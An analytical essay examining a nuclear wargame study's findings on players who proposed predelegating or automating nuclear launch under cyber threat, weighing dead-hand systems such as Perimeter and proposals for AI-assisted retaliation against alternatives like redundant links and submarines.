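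Part of this confidence was reasonable. Teams with the exploit had read that it had "a high probability of success", so expecting it to work was not obviously overconfident. The exploit also made striking first more attractive, because it might prevent the nuclear retaliation that Other State would otherwise launch, at least from its submarines. One player proposed using the cyber attack to remove Other State's second strike and then "overwhelm them with our nuke". The proposal followed from the information in the handout, but the other players refused.

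It is a mistake to treat a cyber attack with a "high probability" of success as one that "will work". If the chance of success was 90 per cent, one attempt in ten would fail, leaving Other State able to launch every surviving weapon just after its neighbour had tried to disarm it. Even a successful attack might end while the bombers were still in the air, since nobody knew how long it would last. A plan to destroy the enemy's arsenal during the cyber attack therefore depends on the attack working, lasting long enough and reaching the submarines.

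In her 2026 article, Schneider links such confidence to the design of the target's network. Attackers can be most confident of a lasting effect, and are most tempted to escalate deliberately, when the network runs through a few large hubs. Duplicate nodes and pathways make the result harder to predict, which should make an attacker hesitate. The handouts described a command system that one attack could silence, so the exploit teams had more reason for confidence than a real attacker facing a large nuclear power. But the control team that proposed to deter nuclear war by hacking knew nothing about Other State's network except that the team had no access to it.

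## Automation, predelegation and "dead hand": what the players ordered

An officer with predelegated authority may decide not to launch because a report looks odd, while an automated system launches whenever its conditions are met. Players often left this difference unclear by writing "autonomous" or "dead hand" without saying who or what would launch.

### Who judges, who releases and who can stop it

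The main arrangements can be told apart by who or what judges that the launch conditions are met, who or what releases the weapon, and whether anyone can stop the launch.

| Arrangement | Who or what judges | Who or what releases | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | An officer with advance authority | That officer and the crews below | The officer, or the leader if communications return |
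| Automated launch | A machine | A machine | Anyone who can still switch it off |
| Launch on warning | Usually the leader, from sensor reports | Crews, on the leader's order | The leader, until the order goes out |
| Dead hand | An officer or a machine | An officer or a machine | Depends on the design |

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe American predelegation instructions that let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from the president. The instructions implemented an authorisation President Eisenhower gave in May 1957. He wrote parts of them himself and wanted every commander briefed so that they would all understand the instructions the same way. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

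The conditions could be broad. Under President Johnson, a plan called Project Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 his advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

An officer with advance authority must hold everything needed to launch, including any codes. Feaver and Geers point out that such an officer could make an unauthorised launch look genuine to everyone further down the chain. The president can in theory take the authority back when communications return, but Feaver and Geers expect this to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

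A president who predelegates stays in office and gives commanders only the powers specified in the instructions. Under succession, the whole office passes to the next civilian in line. Under devolution, military command passes to the secretary of defence and then to the next-ranking officer.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines an automated launch system as a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. People still decide when to activate the system and what should trigger it, but they do so before they know what the sensors will report.

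Launch on warning means launching after sensors detect incoming missiles but before the missiles land. The term describes only the timing, so either a president or a machine could make the decision. Andersen (2023) writes in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article in The Atlantic, that early radar gave an hour or more of warning against bombers, but a missile from a nearby submarine may leave a president fifteen minutes or less. The later Hoover form with a box for automation offered players an automated launch on warning.

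A dead hand is meant to ensure retaliation after an attack has left the leaders dead or out of contact. Either standing orders to submarine captains or a computer wired to missile silos would do this, so a plan that mentions only a "dead hand" leaves all three questions open.

### Perimeter, a machine with an officer at the end

The Soviet Union built the best-known dead hand, called Perimeter, during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once the system was active, it used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

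In this account, machines checked whether the conditions were met, but a person released the weapons and could refuse, so launch was not fully automatic. That person would have had little information beyond instrument readings indicating a nuclear explosion and the lack of any answer from Moscow.

Andersen describes Perimeter without the official in the bunker. In his version, a command centre outside Moscow loses contact with the Kremlin, a machine checks the air above the capital for flashes and radioactivity, and all the remaining Soviet missiles launch. In both accounts, someone had to activate the system first, and it needed both a lost link and signs of a nuclear explosion. They differ on which area the sensors monitored and, more importantly, on whether a human took the last step before launch.

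Schwartz and Horowitz do not classify Perimeter consistently. They call it "semiautonomous", but they also cite it as an example of an automated launch system and, elsewhere, of delegating authority to lower-level commanders. Feaver and Geers, writing about predelegation, compare its automatic character to the Soviet "Dead Hand". All of these labels make some sense for a machine that hands authority to a person. Perimeter probably kept a person in the last step, since the more detailed account includes the official and the shorter one may simply have left him out.

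It is unclear whether that is still true in Russia. Andersen reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", and that a former commander claimed in 2018 that it had been improved, but neither remark establishes who or what would now give the final order.

An intruder who cut the Kremlin's communications would not have triggered Perimeter, because its sensors also had to detect a nuclear explosion. Suppose that, during a crisis, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sensors wrongly report an explosion and a 1 in 10 chance that the link fails for some other reason. If these faults are independent, a system that requires both signals will respond wrongly in about 0.1 per cent of crises, compared with about 11 per cent for a system that responds to either one.

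### Five passages from the players

Schneider and colleagues quote four response plans and one survey answer that suggest delegating or automating nuclear launches. Their footnotes identify each team by a code such as 27MAY2032D, which means the session of 27 May 2020, group 3, second scenario, team D. Group 1 had the full treatment, group 2 had only the exploit, group 3 had only the vulnerability, and group 4 was the control. The codes match the article's descriptions of teams elsewhere. For example, a team described as a control team has group number 4 in its code.

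| Wording | Session | Group | Scenario | Who would launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lower level commanders" | Naval War College, November 2018 | Full treatment | First | Officers |
| "autonomic" authority | MIT, January 2020 | Vulnerability only | Second | Probably officers |
| "dead hand orders" | Virtual, May 2020 | Vulnerability only | Second | Unclear |
| "an autonomous level" | Virtual, May 2020 | Vulnerability only | Second | Unclear |
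| "devolution and autonomy" | Naval War College, August 2019 | Vulnerability only | Second | Probably officers |

All five passages came from teams that had read about a weakness in their own NC3. The survey answer could only have come from such a team, because only players with a vulnerability received the question.

Much of the difficulty in classifying the players' orders comes from the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a weapon that acts without an operator, but a soldier may use it for a unit of people that acts without waiting for headquarters. Many of the players were naval officers or other officials, so the second meaning would have been natural to them.

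The 2018 Naval War College team stated its plan most clearly. It would separate part of its nuclear deterrent from NC3 by "delegating authority to lower level commanders", and tell Other State that it had done so. The commanders would retaliate after a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3". This is predelegation, in which people still judge the situation and release the weapons.

Schneider and colleagues introduce this plan as perhaps the most alarming, and the second condition justifies the description. Perimeter required a lost link as well as a nuclear explosion, but these commanders could launch after an attack on the command system alone. They would also have had trouble recognising a covert attack. An officer whose line went dead would have to decide whether the enemy had cut it or equipment had failed, and separation from NC3 would leave fewer ways to check. The cabinet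 might also struggle to call the officer off. Schneider lists predelegation among the factors that affect the chance of accidental nuclear use, and a launch by an officer who mistook a broken cable for an attack would be an example.

If Other State had used only a cyber attack, the commanders' "retaliation" would have been the first use of nuclear weapons. No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but that count apparently excludes conditional orders to launch one later. The session on that date covered only the first scenario, so there is no second plan showing whether the team would have kept the order after an invasion.

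The MIT team went further, wanting to "cut off NC3" and announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to launch a retaliatory strike if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war". A conventional defeat could therefore have led to nuclear first use, even though this was a vulnerability-only team, and that group recorded no nuclear use. The earlier evidence of restraint among such teams applies only to immediate launches.

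This order probably meant human commanders, since sites and submarines have crews and governments usually give "authority" to people. The word "autonomic" doesn't settle this, because Schneider and colleagues print it in square brackets, which normally mark a word that an editor has changed or supplied. The team might have written "automatic", which would suggest a machine, or "autonomous", which could describe either a machine or a human commander.

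The plan also doesn't make clear whose NC3 the team wanted to cut off. Schneider and colleagues interpret it as an attack on Other State's command system, but the team had no exploit, and the rest of the sentence is about its own forces. The team may have meant to disconnect its own vulnerable network and leave each site to act alone, which would make more sense of the order. The team also put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been bluffing, with no plan to hand over any authority.

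One of the virtual teams wrote that it would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level". It did not specify what it would disable. The team could have meant cutting the network's outside connections and letting each base run its own equipment, or it could have meant handing control to software. The passage does not mention launching anything, so it might describe a defence against hackers that would not change who could order a nuclear strike.

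The other virtual team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Orders are usually given to people rather than computers, so the wording weakly suggests that people would carry them out. "Emphasize" suggests that the orders already existed or that the team mainly wanted Other State to hear about them. The team also planned to emphasise that "preemption is a way of getting them killed as well", and Schneider and colleagues quote the plan as an example of deterrent signalling.

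The survey answer most clearly suggests a move away from computers. A player at the Naval War College in 2019 wrote that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command". It had also encouraged "de-digitization" and a move to analogue command and control, the player wrote. Someone who distrusts digital equipment this much is unlikely to want software to launch the missiles. The player probably used "devolution" loosely to mean passing control down the ranks, not in the legal sense that Feaver and Geers give it. The answer describes an incentive rather than an order, so it doesn't show what the team finally wrote in its plan.

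None of the five quoted passages mentions a computer, sensor or algorithm making the decision, or explains how anyone could cancel the arrangement. Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were "willing to remove the human from the loop", and some of these teams may well have wanted that. But the quotations support only the weaker conclusion that some players wanted to remove the cabinet from the decision.

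### How many teams is "many"?

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation, or even to automation, to overcome the vulnerability. They do not report how many teams chose predelegation, automation, or at least one of the two. This is surprising because their definition of strategic stability included whether teams predelegated authority or used automated systems, and they counted counterforce plans from the same written descriptions.

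Their use of "many" elsewhere gives only a rough idea of the number. They apply it to actions that 30 to 40 per cent of teams chose in the first scenario, such as nuclear alert. They also write that many full-treatment teams felt pressure to use their exploit because of their own vulnerability, but the footnote for that claim lists only five different teams. About 59 teams had a vulnerability, so the number that delegated or automated could be about 18, if "many" means 30 per cent, or as low as five on the looser usage.

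The five passages came from five different teams, so at least 8 per cent of the teams with a vulnerability raised one of these ideas, counting a survey answer. The minimum for orders that clearly put a machine in charge is zero. Without separate counts for all four groups, nobody can tell how much more common these orders were among teams with a vulnerability, which limits any claim about cause.

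### Schneider's account to The Atlantic

Three months before the article appeared, Schneider gave Andersen a stronger account of what players had wanted. She said that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command and control wanted to automate their launch capability completely. Andersen writes that they wanted algorithms to determine when a nuclear counterstrike was appropriate, and that they pursued this strategy "with surprising regularity".

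Andersen mentions players who gave launch authority to officers at missile sites, then writes that a different strategy unsettled Schneider most, so automation here can't simply be a looser word for predelegation. Schneider apparently saw two separate kinds of order and thought the automated kind was common.

Schneider had access to much more than the quoted passages, including notes on some of the discussions. A player may have argued aloud for a computer to control the missiles while the team wrote only "autonomous" on its form. Her account is therefore evidence that some players wanted machines to decide.

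The magazine version is weaker evidence about how many did. It is also imprecise elsewhere: it puts the players in the West Wing as an American cabinet, though the game used a fictional country, and it emphasises former heads of state and senior NATO officers without mentioning the students. The five passages are also hard to reconcile with frequent and explicit demands for full automation. Authors would normally illustrate such a worrying result with the most explicit order they had, but the plan that Schneider and colleagues found most alarming gave authority to human commanders.

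Both accounts describe the players' automation orders as vague. According to Andersen, players did not usually specify them with an engineer's precision, and he asks whether a country could set up an automated system before the crisis ended. Our State's command system was centralised, so a cabinet that wanted an automatic launcher would apparently have had to build or adapt one during an invasion. The cabinet could have predelegated authority much faster, provided the officers had the means to launch.

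Schneider also told Andersen that there is "wishful thinking about this technology", and that she feared leaders would use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms themselves were. Her comments were about future leaders as well as the game. None of the passages in the 2023 article mentions AI.

### How to separate the categories

Researchers could settle part of this by going back to the plans. Schneider and colleagues have placed replication files in Harvard's public Dataverse archive. With the full text of the 115 plans from the first scenario and the 97 from the second, two people could read all 212 and independently record the following for each:

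- whether the plan changes who or what can launch nuclear weapons;
- whether a person, a machine or something unspecified judges that the conditions are met;
- whether a person, a machine or something unspecified releases the weapons;
- whether anyone can cancel the arrangement, and how;
- what triggers a launch: a nuclear explosion, a warning of incoming missiles, a loss of communications, an attack on NC3 or defeat in the war;
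- whether the team orders a real change or only wants to announce one.

The people reading the plans should not know which handouts a team had. Otherwise they might take "autonomous" to mean a machine when a vulnerable team wrote it and a local commander when a control team did. Someone would need to remove the team codes first, since they reveal the group, but some plans would still reveal it by mentioning the vulnerability.

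High agreement between the two readers could be misleading if automation is rare. Suppose that each marks 5 per cent of plans as automated. If they did so completely at random, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 per cent, of the plans, mostly because both had marked "no". Agreement on 90 per cent would then be slightly worse than chance. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

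kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this example it is about −0.05.

The researchers should also keep the "unspecified" answers and report a range. The low figure would count only plans that clearly put a machine in charge, and the high figure would add every plan that might. The range for the five passages above is zero to four, because none clearly puts a machine in charge and only the order to "lower level commanders" rules it out. A range that wide across all the plans would show that the players' wording is too vague to give a precise rate.

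The survey answers might clarify what a team meant by "autonomous" if a teammate mentioned submarine captains or a computer. Where the surveys and the organisers' notes don't clarify this, the question will probably stay open, because the organisers collected no identifying information and cannot easily ask the players.

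## The argument for automatic retaliation under cyber attack

None of the players quoted in the 2023 article gave a full argument for taking the launch decision away from the cabinet. Their reasoning is easy enough to reconstruct:

1. Deterrence needs assured retaliation.
2. A cyber attack may stop the launch order from reaching the weapons.
3. A system that needs no order is immune to that kind of attack.
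4. The country should therefore automate its retaliation.

A cabinet with less than an hour to decide, and no repair option in its handout, could easily find this argument persuasive, but each step has problems.

### Where the steps are weak

Deterrence does not need retaliation to be certain, so it can work despite considerable doubt about the launch order. Even if a cyber attack had a 90 per cent chance of disabling Our State's whole arsenal, Other State would still face a one-in-ten chance of losing its own cities. Few governments would accept that risk for a coastal province, though one that expected to be destroyed anyway might.

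Retaliation also doesn't have to be quick. If hackers cut the line between a cabinet and its submarines for two days and nothing else happens, the cabinet can still order retaliation on the third day. The cut is dangerous if the enemy uses those two days to destroy the weapons or kill the people who would give the order.

Some countries have more reason to fear cyber attack than others. In 2019 Lindsay rated the risk of nuclear escalation from rivals' cyber operations as high for North Korea, moderate for the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan, and low for Britain, France, India and Israel. These are one scholar's rough judgements, but they suggest that the argument is strongest for a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences. Such a country may also have few sensors to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

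The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an automatic launcher would be immune to cyber attack. The launcher needs no order from the capital, but it still needs sensors, a computer and a link to the weapons. Lindsay makes this point about the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which hackers could disable by disconnecting its sensors or blocking its launch commands. They could also set it off, on purpose or by mistake.

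If the computer sends its launch command over the same line the president would have used, an attack that cuts the line would block a command from either one. A designer can avoid this problem by placing the computer beside the weapons or giving it a separate channel, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter's code-transmitting missiles, but a living president could also use a separate channel.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only having some way to retaliate when no orders come from the capital. It does not establish whether a person or a machine should carry out the launch. A submarine captain with sealed instructions, for example, could also act without further orders.

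### Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the best-known published case for automation before most of the wargame sessions had taken place. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argue that the United States may need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

They worry most that newer weapons will leave a president even less time to respond than existing missiles do. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might strike six minutes after launch. A president could not confirm the attack, choose a response and send the order in that time.

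Lowther and McGiffin's second concern is threats to the command system. They fear that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy key parts of NC3 before the main attack. After such a strike, or after an electromagnetic or cyber attack, leaders would have to rely on a "thin line" of surviving communications. They mention cyber attack only briefly, so their case only partly overlaps with the players' argument.

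In their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. The system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They list three other ways to deal with shrinking decision time:

- a tougher second-strike force, for example with missiles on roads and railways, that could absorb a surprise attack;
- a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent;
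- placing American missiles close enough to an adversary to shorten its decision time too, in the hope of forcing arms control talks.

They admit that artificial intelligence is "no panacea", and that which option the country picks is not their primary concern.

About five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* gave a more detailed design. Soon after taking office, the president would work through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the closest option and authorise the response on its own. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

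The proposal addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so one could have to decide in under ten minutes without any practice. Choosing in calm conditions might well produce better decisions. But manual mode already provides that benefit, and it keeps a person who can notice when the plan doesn't fit the situation. Automatic mode has an added benefit only if the president is dead, out of contact or too slow to respond.

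They also say that their approach avoids giving artificial intelligence the authority to decide. This seems inconsistent with automatic mode, because finding the "closest" option takes judgement. For example, the president might have chosen responses only to a large Russian strike and a large Chinese one. If a single warhead of uncertain origin then hit an American base, the machine would pick a plan that the president had not chosen for that attack.

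This design is meant to trigger only on an attack with nuclear weapons, so a silent telephone line alone would not set it off. That makes it considerably safer than the order from the Naval War College team that would have let commanders retaliate for an attack on NC3, but also a poor answer to the players' problem. Our State needed six to twelve hours to launch, so deciding in seconds would have saved very little time, and the design still has to get its command to the weapons.

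O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that decision time has shrunk much. He writes that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports, but not a command base in Nebraska. He accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a problem, but says the problem has existed for decades.

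O'Brien does not discuss the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, which Lowther and McGiffin described as still in development. Even that weapon would not force a six-minute decision on a country whose submarines could retaliate the next day. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the first one. But an automatic launch would not stop warheads already in flight. It protects those people mainly by deterring an attack, and a force that can survive one also does that.

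### Hacked software, false signals and dead lines

An automatic system would itself be software connected to a network, which is what the players feared. Its defenders can reply that engineers could isolate it, and that Lindsay thinks gaining remote access to a nuclear command system is extremely hard. But if engineers can build a network secure enough for a machine's launch command, they can probably build one secure enough for the president's. The reply works best for a very simple machine, such as a few sensors wired directly to a missile silo, which would be hard to hack but would have very little information about what was happening.

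Sensors can be deceived even if nobody tampers with the software. O'Brien expects an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and to attack them once fighting starts. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that making AI systems resistant to deliberate deception has proved very hard, and that there is no data from real nuclear wars to train them on.

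Lowther and McGiffin's answer is to have several differently designed algorithms perform each function. The system forwards an assessment only if all of them agree, and otherwise a human has to step in. Suppose there are three algorithms, and each wrongly reports an attack in 1 per cent of crises without one. If their errors are independent, all three will report a false attack in only one such crisis in a million.

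Requiring all three algorithms to agree is a big improvement, but all three would detect a real attack only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In the other 14 per cent, the system would turn to a human, who may be unreachable because of the attack that automation was meant to overcome. The one-in-a-million figure also no longer holds if an intruder fakes the data that all three algorithms read.

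O'Brien concedes that humans would also struggle with corrupted data, but their record with false alarms is surprisingly good. Lindsay mentions radar operators who mistook geese or reflections from the moon for missiles, and a training tape of a Soviet attack that someone loaded into the live American warning system. He counts hundreds, if not thousands, of false alarms that led to no launch, and asks whether the cause was luck or good organisation. Either way, people had a chance to disbelieve the alarms, which an automatic launcher would remove.

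A lost link is even more ambiguous than a radar signal. Suppose an enemy cuts the line as a prelude to nuclear attack in 1 per cent of crises, while ordinary faults cut it in 10 per cent. A cut line would then signal an attack about one time in eleven. The sensible response to this ambiguity is to require evidence of a nuclear explosion as well, as Perimeter did. The later American proposal requires at least a detected strike.

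An attack on NC3 is the worst trigger for automatic retaliation, because such a trigger turns a computer intrusion into a nuclear war. Governments break into each other's military networks both to spy and to sabotage, and Lindsay explains that a defender who finds an intruder often can't tell spying from sabotage. The intruder may only have wanted to check that the other side's weapons were under control, or may have been attacking a network that NC3 shares with conventional forces.

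Supporters could argue that the trigger would deter everyone from intruding on NC3, but this assumes that every spy agency knows which networks are covered and never makes a mistake, and that no third country wants to start the war by staging an intrusion and having another country blamed. Lindsay considers such a deception unlikely, partly because the victim would have to be gullible and impulsive enough to retaliate against the wrong country. However, a machine programmed to retaliate for an intrusion could be fooled about who was responsible and launch before anyone had checked.

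The same problem affects much of his list of 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. He says several of them, including a misread warning, need an extra assumption to explain why leaders would not wait for better information. Assuming that retaliation is triggered automatically would provide that explanation.

### How centralised and distrusted networks fail

Schneider's 2026 article on nuclear networks helps explain where an automatic launcher would be vulnerable. She treats a nuclear force as a set of nodes, such as satellites, command posts and submarines, joined by communication links. A node with many links is a hub. Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics, describes how many nodes or links a network can lose before it stops working. The internet can lose many at random and keep working, while a network built around a few hubs may fail after losing one or two of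 them.

Schneider combines this with entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces, to predict which kind of nuclear use is most likely:

| | Few large hubs and few paths | Many small nodes and many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but slowest and most expensive |

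The deliberate use in the table is a first strike by a confident attacker. Entanglement makes the attacker less sure what it is hitting, which makes it less tempted to strike first but also makes misunderstanding more likely.

Governments accept centralised command so that very few people can order a launch. Modern warning networks have become centralised because their data flow into a few processing centres. These networks have many more sensors than before, so losing one matters less. Schneider thinks it would be difficult to blind a processing centre, but easier and more dangerous to feed it false data.

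In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she illustrates the problem of trust with a story from her time as a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. While watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack, she saw something moving south. A more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were running at that hour and that they tended to malfunction in a particular way, so she could ignore that part of the picture and still believe the rest. With today's mass of sensors and algorithms, she thinks she would have to believe everything or nothing.

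Schneider does not assess automatic launch in either account, but her argument gives several reasons to be wary of it. An automatic launcher would be a new hub and an attractive target, since an enemy who disabled it would remove the promised retaliation. Connecting it to many sensors would make it harder to disable but would add complexity, which her table associates with accidents. The machine would also need to recognize and discount an unreliable source, as her colleague did that evening. Programmers can write rules for the faults they know about, but an intruder will look for faults those rules don't cover.

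Her own remedies are to duplicate the important nodes or, more cheaply, to defend the few that exist. The second option depends on the defenders beating the attackers, which nobody can prove in advance. She also wants crews to train for failures and keep the ability to operate manually.

### When automation would reduce the risk

Automation might still be worth its dangers if it deterred enough attacks. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the conditions under which it would be.

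Suppose there is a 2.0 per cent chance that the enemy will launch a nuclear attack during a crisis. Suppose also that automatic retaliation cuts this to 1.6 per cent but adds a 0.5 per cent chance that the machine launches when there is no attack. The total chance of nuclear war then rises from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent.

More generally, automation reduces the expected harm if:

(p₀ − p₁) × A > f × F

Here p₀ is the chance of attack without automation, p₁ is the chance with it, and f is the added chance of a false launch. A is the harm from an enemy attack and F is the harm from a false launch. If the two harms are equal, automation leaves the expected harm unchanged when f equals p₀ − p₁, 0.4 per cent in this example. If f is 0.5 per cent, automation reduces the expected harm only if an enemy attack is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false launch. It is hard to argue that an attack would be that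 much worse, because the victim of a false launch would probably fire back.

The answer is sensitive to the numbers, as these variations show. They assume equal harms. In both the more dangerous and the less dangerous crises, automation still cuts the chance of attack by a fifth.

| Case | War risk without automation | Attack risk with automation | False-launch risk | War risk with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
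| Original example | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Safer machine | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| More dangerous crisis | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Less dangerous crisis | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Better links as the alternative | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

If automation carries a 0.5 per cent risk of false launch and cuts the chance of attack by one-fifth, it helps only when that chance would otherwise exceed 2.5 per cent. This partly supports Lowther and McGiffin's idea of leaving the system in manual mode until a severe crisis, because a system left on in quiet years would keep adding risk while deterring few attacks. But an enemy is also most likely to jam sensors and move missiles during a severe crisis, so the false-launch risk probably rises then too.

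The last row of the table matters most for the players' argument, because comparing automation only with doing nothing makes it look better than it is. If better communication links could cut the chance of attack to 1.7 per cent with no added risk of false launch, automation would have to beat 1.7 per cent rather than 2.0, and its false-launch risk would have to be below 0.1 per cent.

The formula also counts an enemy attack as equally harmful with or without automation. If automatic retaliation made the resulting war 10 per cent worse, a 1.6 per cent chance of attack with automation would carry the same expected harm as a 1.76 per cent chance without it. The break-even risk of false launch would then fall from 0.4 to 0.24 per cent.

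Nobody can measure these quantities nearly that precisely. The reduction in attacks depends on what an adversary believes, and no country has a record of how often automatic launchers err in real crises. The calculation can't settle whether to automate, but anyone who recommends automation should be able to explain why the machine's errors would be rarer than the attacks it deters.

### Other ways to get an order through

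The alternatives to automation solve different parts of the problem:

| Option | If hackers block the order | If the leaders are dead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant links | Another link may carry it | A successor must give the order | Cost, and flaws that the links share |
| Survivable submarines | The force can wait for repairs | They need instructions in advance | They still need a link for new orders |
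| Analogue backups | A digital attack may not reach them | A successor must give the order | Less speed and capacity |
| Predelegation | An officer can act alone | An officer can act alone | Mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Automated launch | It works if its own sensors and links do | It can still launch | Nobody can refuse a false alarm |

Redundant communication links are the most direct answer to the threat in the handout, because they leave the cabinet in charge. Schneider recommends many different paths between a government's few trusted command posts. Cables on home territory are the hardest for an attacker to reach, but a leader has to get to a terminal to use them. Satellite links work over long distances but are easier to jam. O'Brien suggests using mobile command posts and restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft so it can stay up longer.

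AI can also help protect a launch order without replacing the person who gives it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, though nuclear operations are not among its main priorities for AI. An error in a cybersecurity system might delay a message or block a legitimate user, which could be serious in a crisis but would not launch a missile.

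Submarines reduce the need for haste, since an enemy that cuts off communication from the capital still can't easily find them. O'Brien proposes giving their captains a letter of last resort, a sealed instruction from the head of government to open if the government appears to have been destroyed. The captains would then have days to listen for signs of life at home before acting. Schneider warns against relying on submarines alone, because she expects them to become easier to find and because a force with only one kind of launcher has fewer ways to launch that can survive an attack.

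The player who wanted "de-digitization" preferred analogue equipment. The idea has some merit. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the American move from analogue to digital systems is creating cyber vulnerabilities that the old equipment did not have in the same form. Replacing the whole network would give up speed and resilience that digital systems provide. A simple backup that can carry a short, authenticated order would give up much less, although bombs and jamming could still stop it.

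Predelegation is the closest substitute for automation, since it works even if the leaders are dead and all communications are cut. To reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, a government can require two officers to agree, require evidence of a nuclear explosion, and tell the officers to wait as long as their weapons are safe. Unlike a machine, the officers can also reject a kind of false alarm that nobody foresaw when writing their instructions.

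## Automatic retaliation as a threat to an adversary

A plan for automated or predelegated retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so some of the wargame teams wanted to publicise theirs. Schneider and colleagues report that these teams meant this partly as a signal to make Other State less confident in its cyber exploit.

Such an announcement can contain two different threats. One is that the exploit will not prevent retaliation for a nuclear attack, and the other is that using the exploit will itself bring a nuclear strike. The Naval War College team that wanted to tell Other State about its commanders' new authority was making both. The first threat is much safer, because if Other State disbelieves it and tries a cyber attack alone, nobody launches anything. Under the second threat, the same attack starts a nuclear war.

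### Giving up control in order to be believed

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying one out would be close to suicide. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. Threats from a calm and sensible leader are especially hard to believe, since the enemy can expect such a person to reconsider at the last moment. Schelling counts it among the paradoxes of deterrence that it does not always help to be, or to seem, fully rational and in control.

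Schelling (1980) proposed a way round this in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. A government does something similar when it puts its missiles on a hair trigger, making war more likely without deciding to start one.

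A government can also try to remove its own choice about whether to retaliate. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees him do it and can still swerve, so if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

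Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automatic launcher comes closer than other nuclear threats to removing the option of backing down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. If a leader makes a public threat or delegates launch authority in advance, somebody still has to decide to launch. A computer would launch even if the result were ruinous, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. An override may weaken the threat, because an enemy may expect a frightened leader to use it. Removing the override makes the threat more believable but also means that nobody can stop a false launch.

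Predelegating launch authority to officers has the opposite strengths to automatic retaliation. A cabinet can do it in an afternoon, so an enemy has little reason to doubt that it has happened, but the enemy can still hope that the officers will refuse to launch.

### What the adversary has to know

For automatic retaliation to deter, the adversary has to know or believe three things:

- the system exists;
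- it is switched on;
- particular actions will set it off.

Automatic retaliation can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American bomber attacks after the Soviet Union has switched on its doomsday machine but before it has told anyone. The machine therefore cannot deter the attack, though it can still destroy the world in response. A cabinet that kept its automatic retaliation system secret for fear of hackers would have the same problem.

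An enemy might not believe a government that announces automatic retaliation, because a leader can make the announcement without having built anything. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned that if the West wanted war, "Our rockets will fly automatically" (Schelling, *Arms and Influence*, reproduced on the website Athenarium). Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for War on the Rocks, that such threats are hard to believe partly because a government can gain by pretending to have a system its enemies fear. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so an enemy has good reason to doubt that they have done so.

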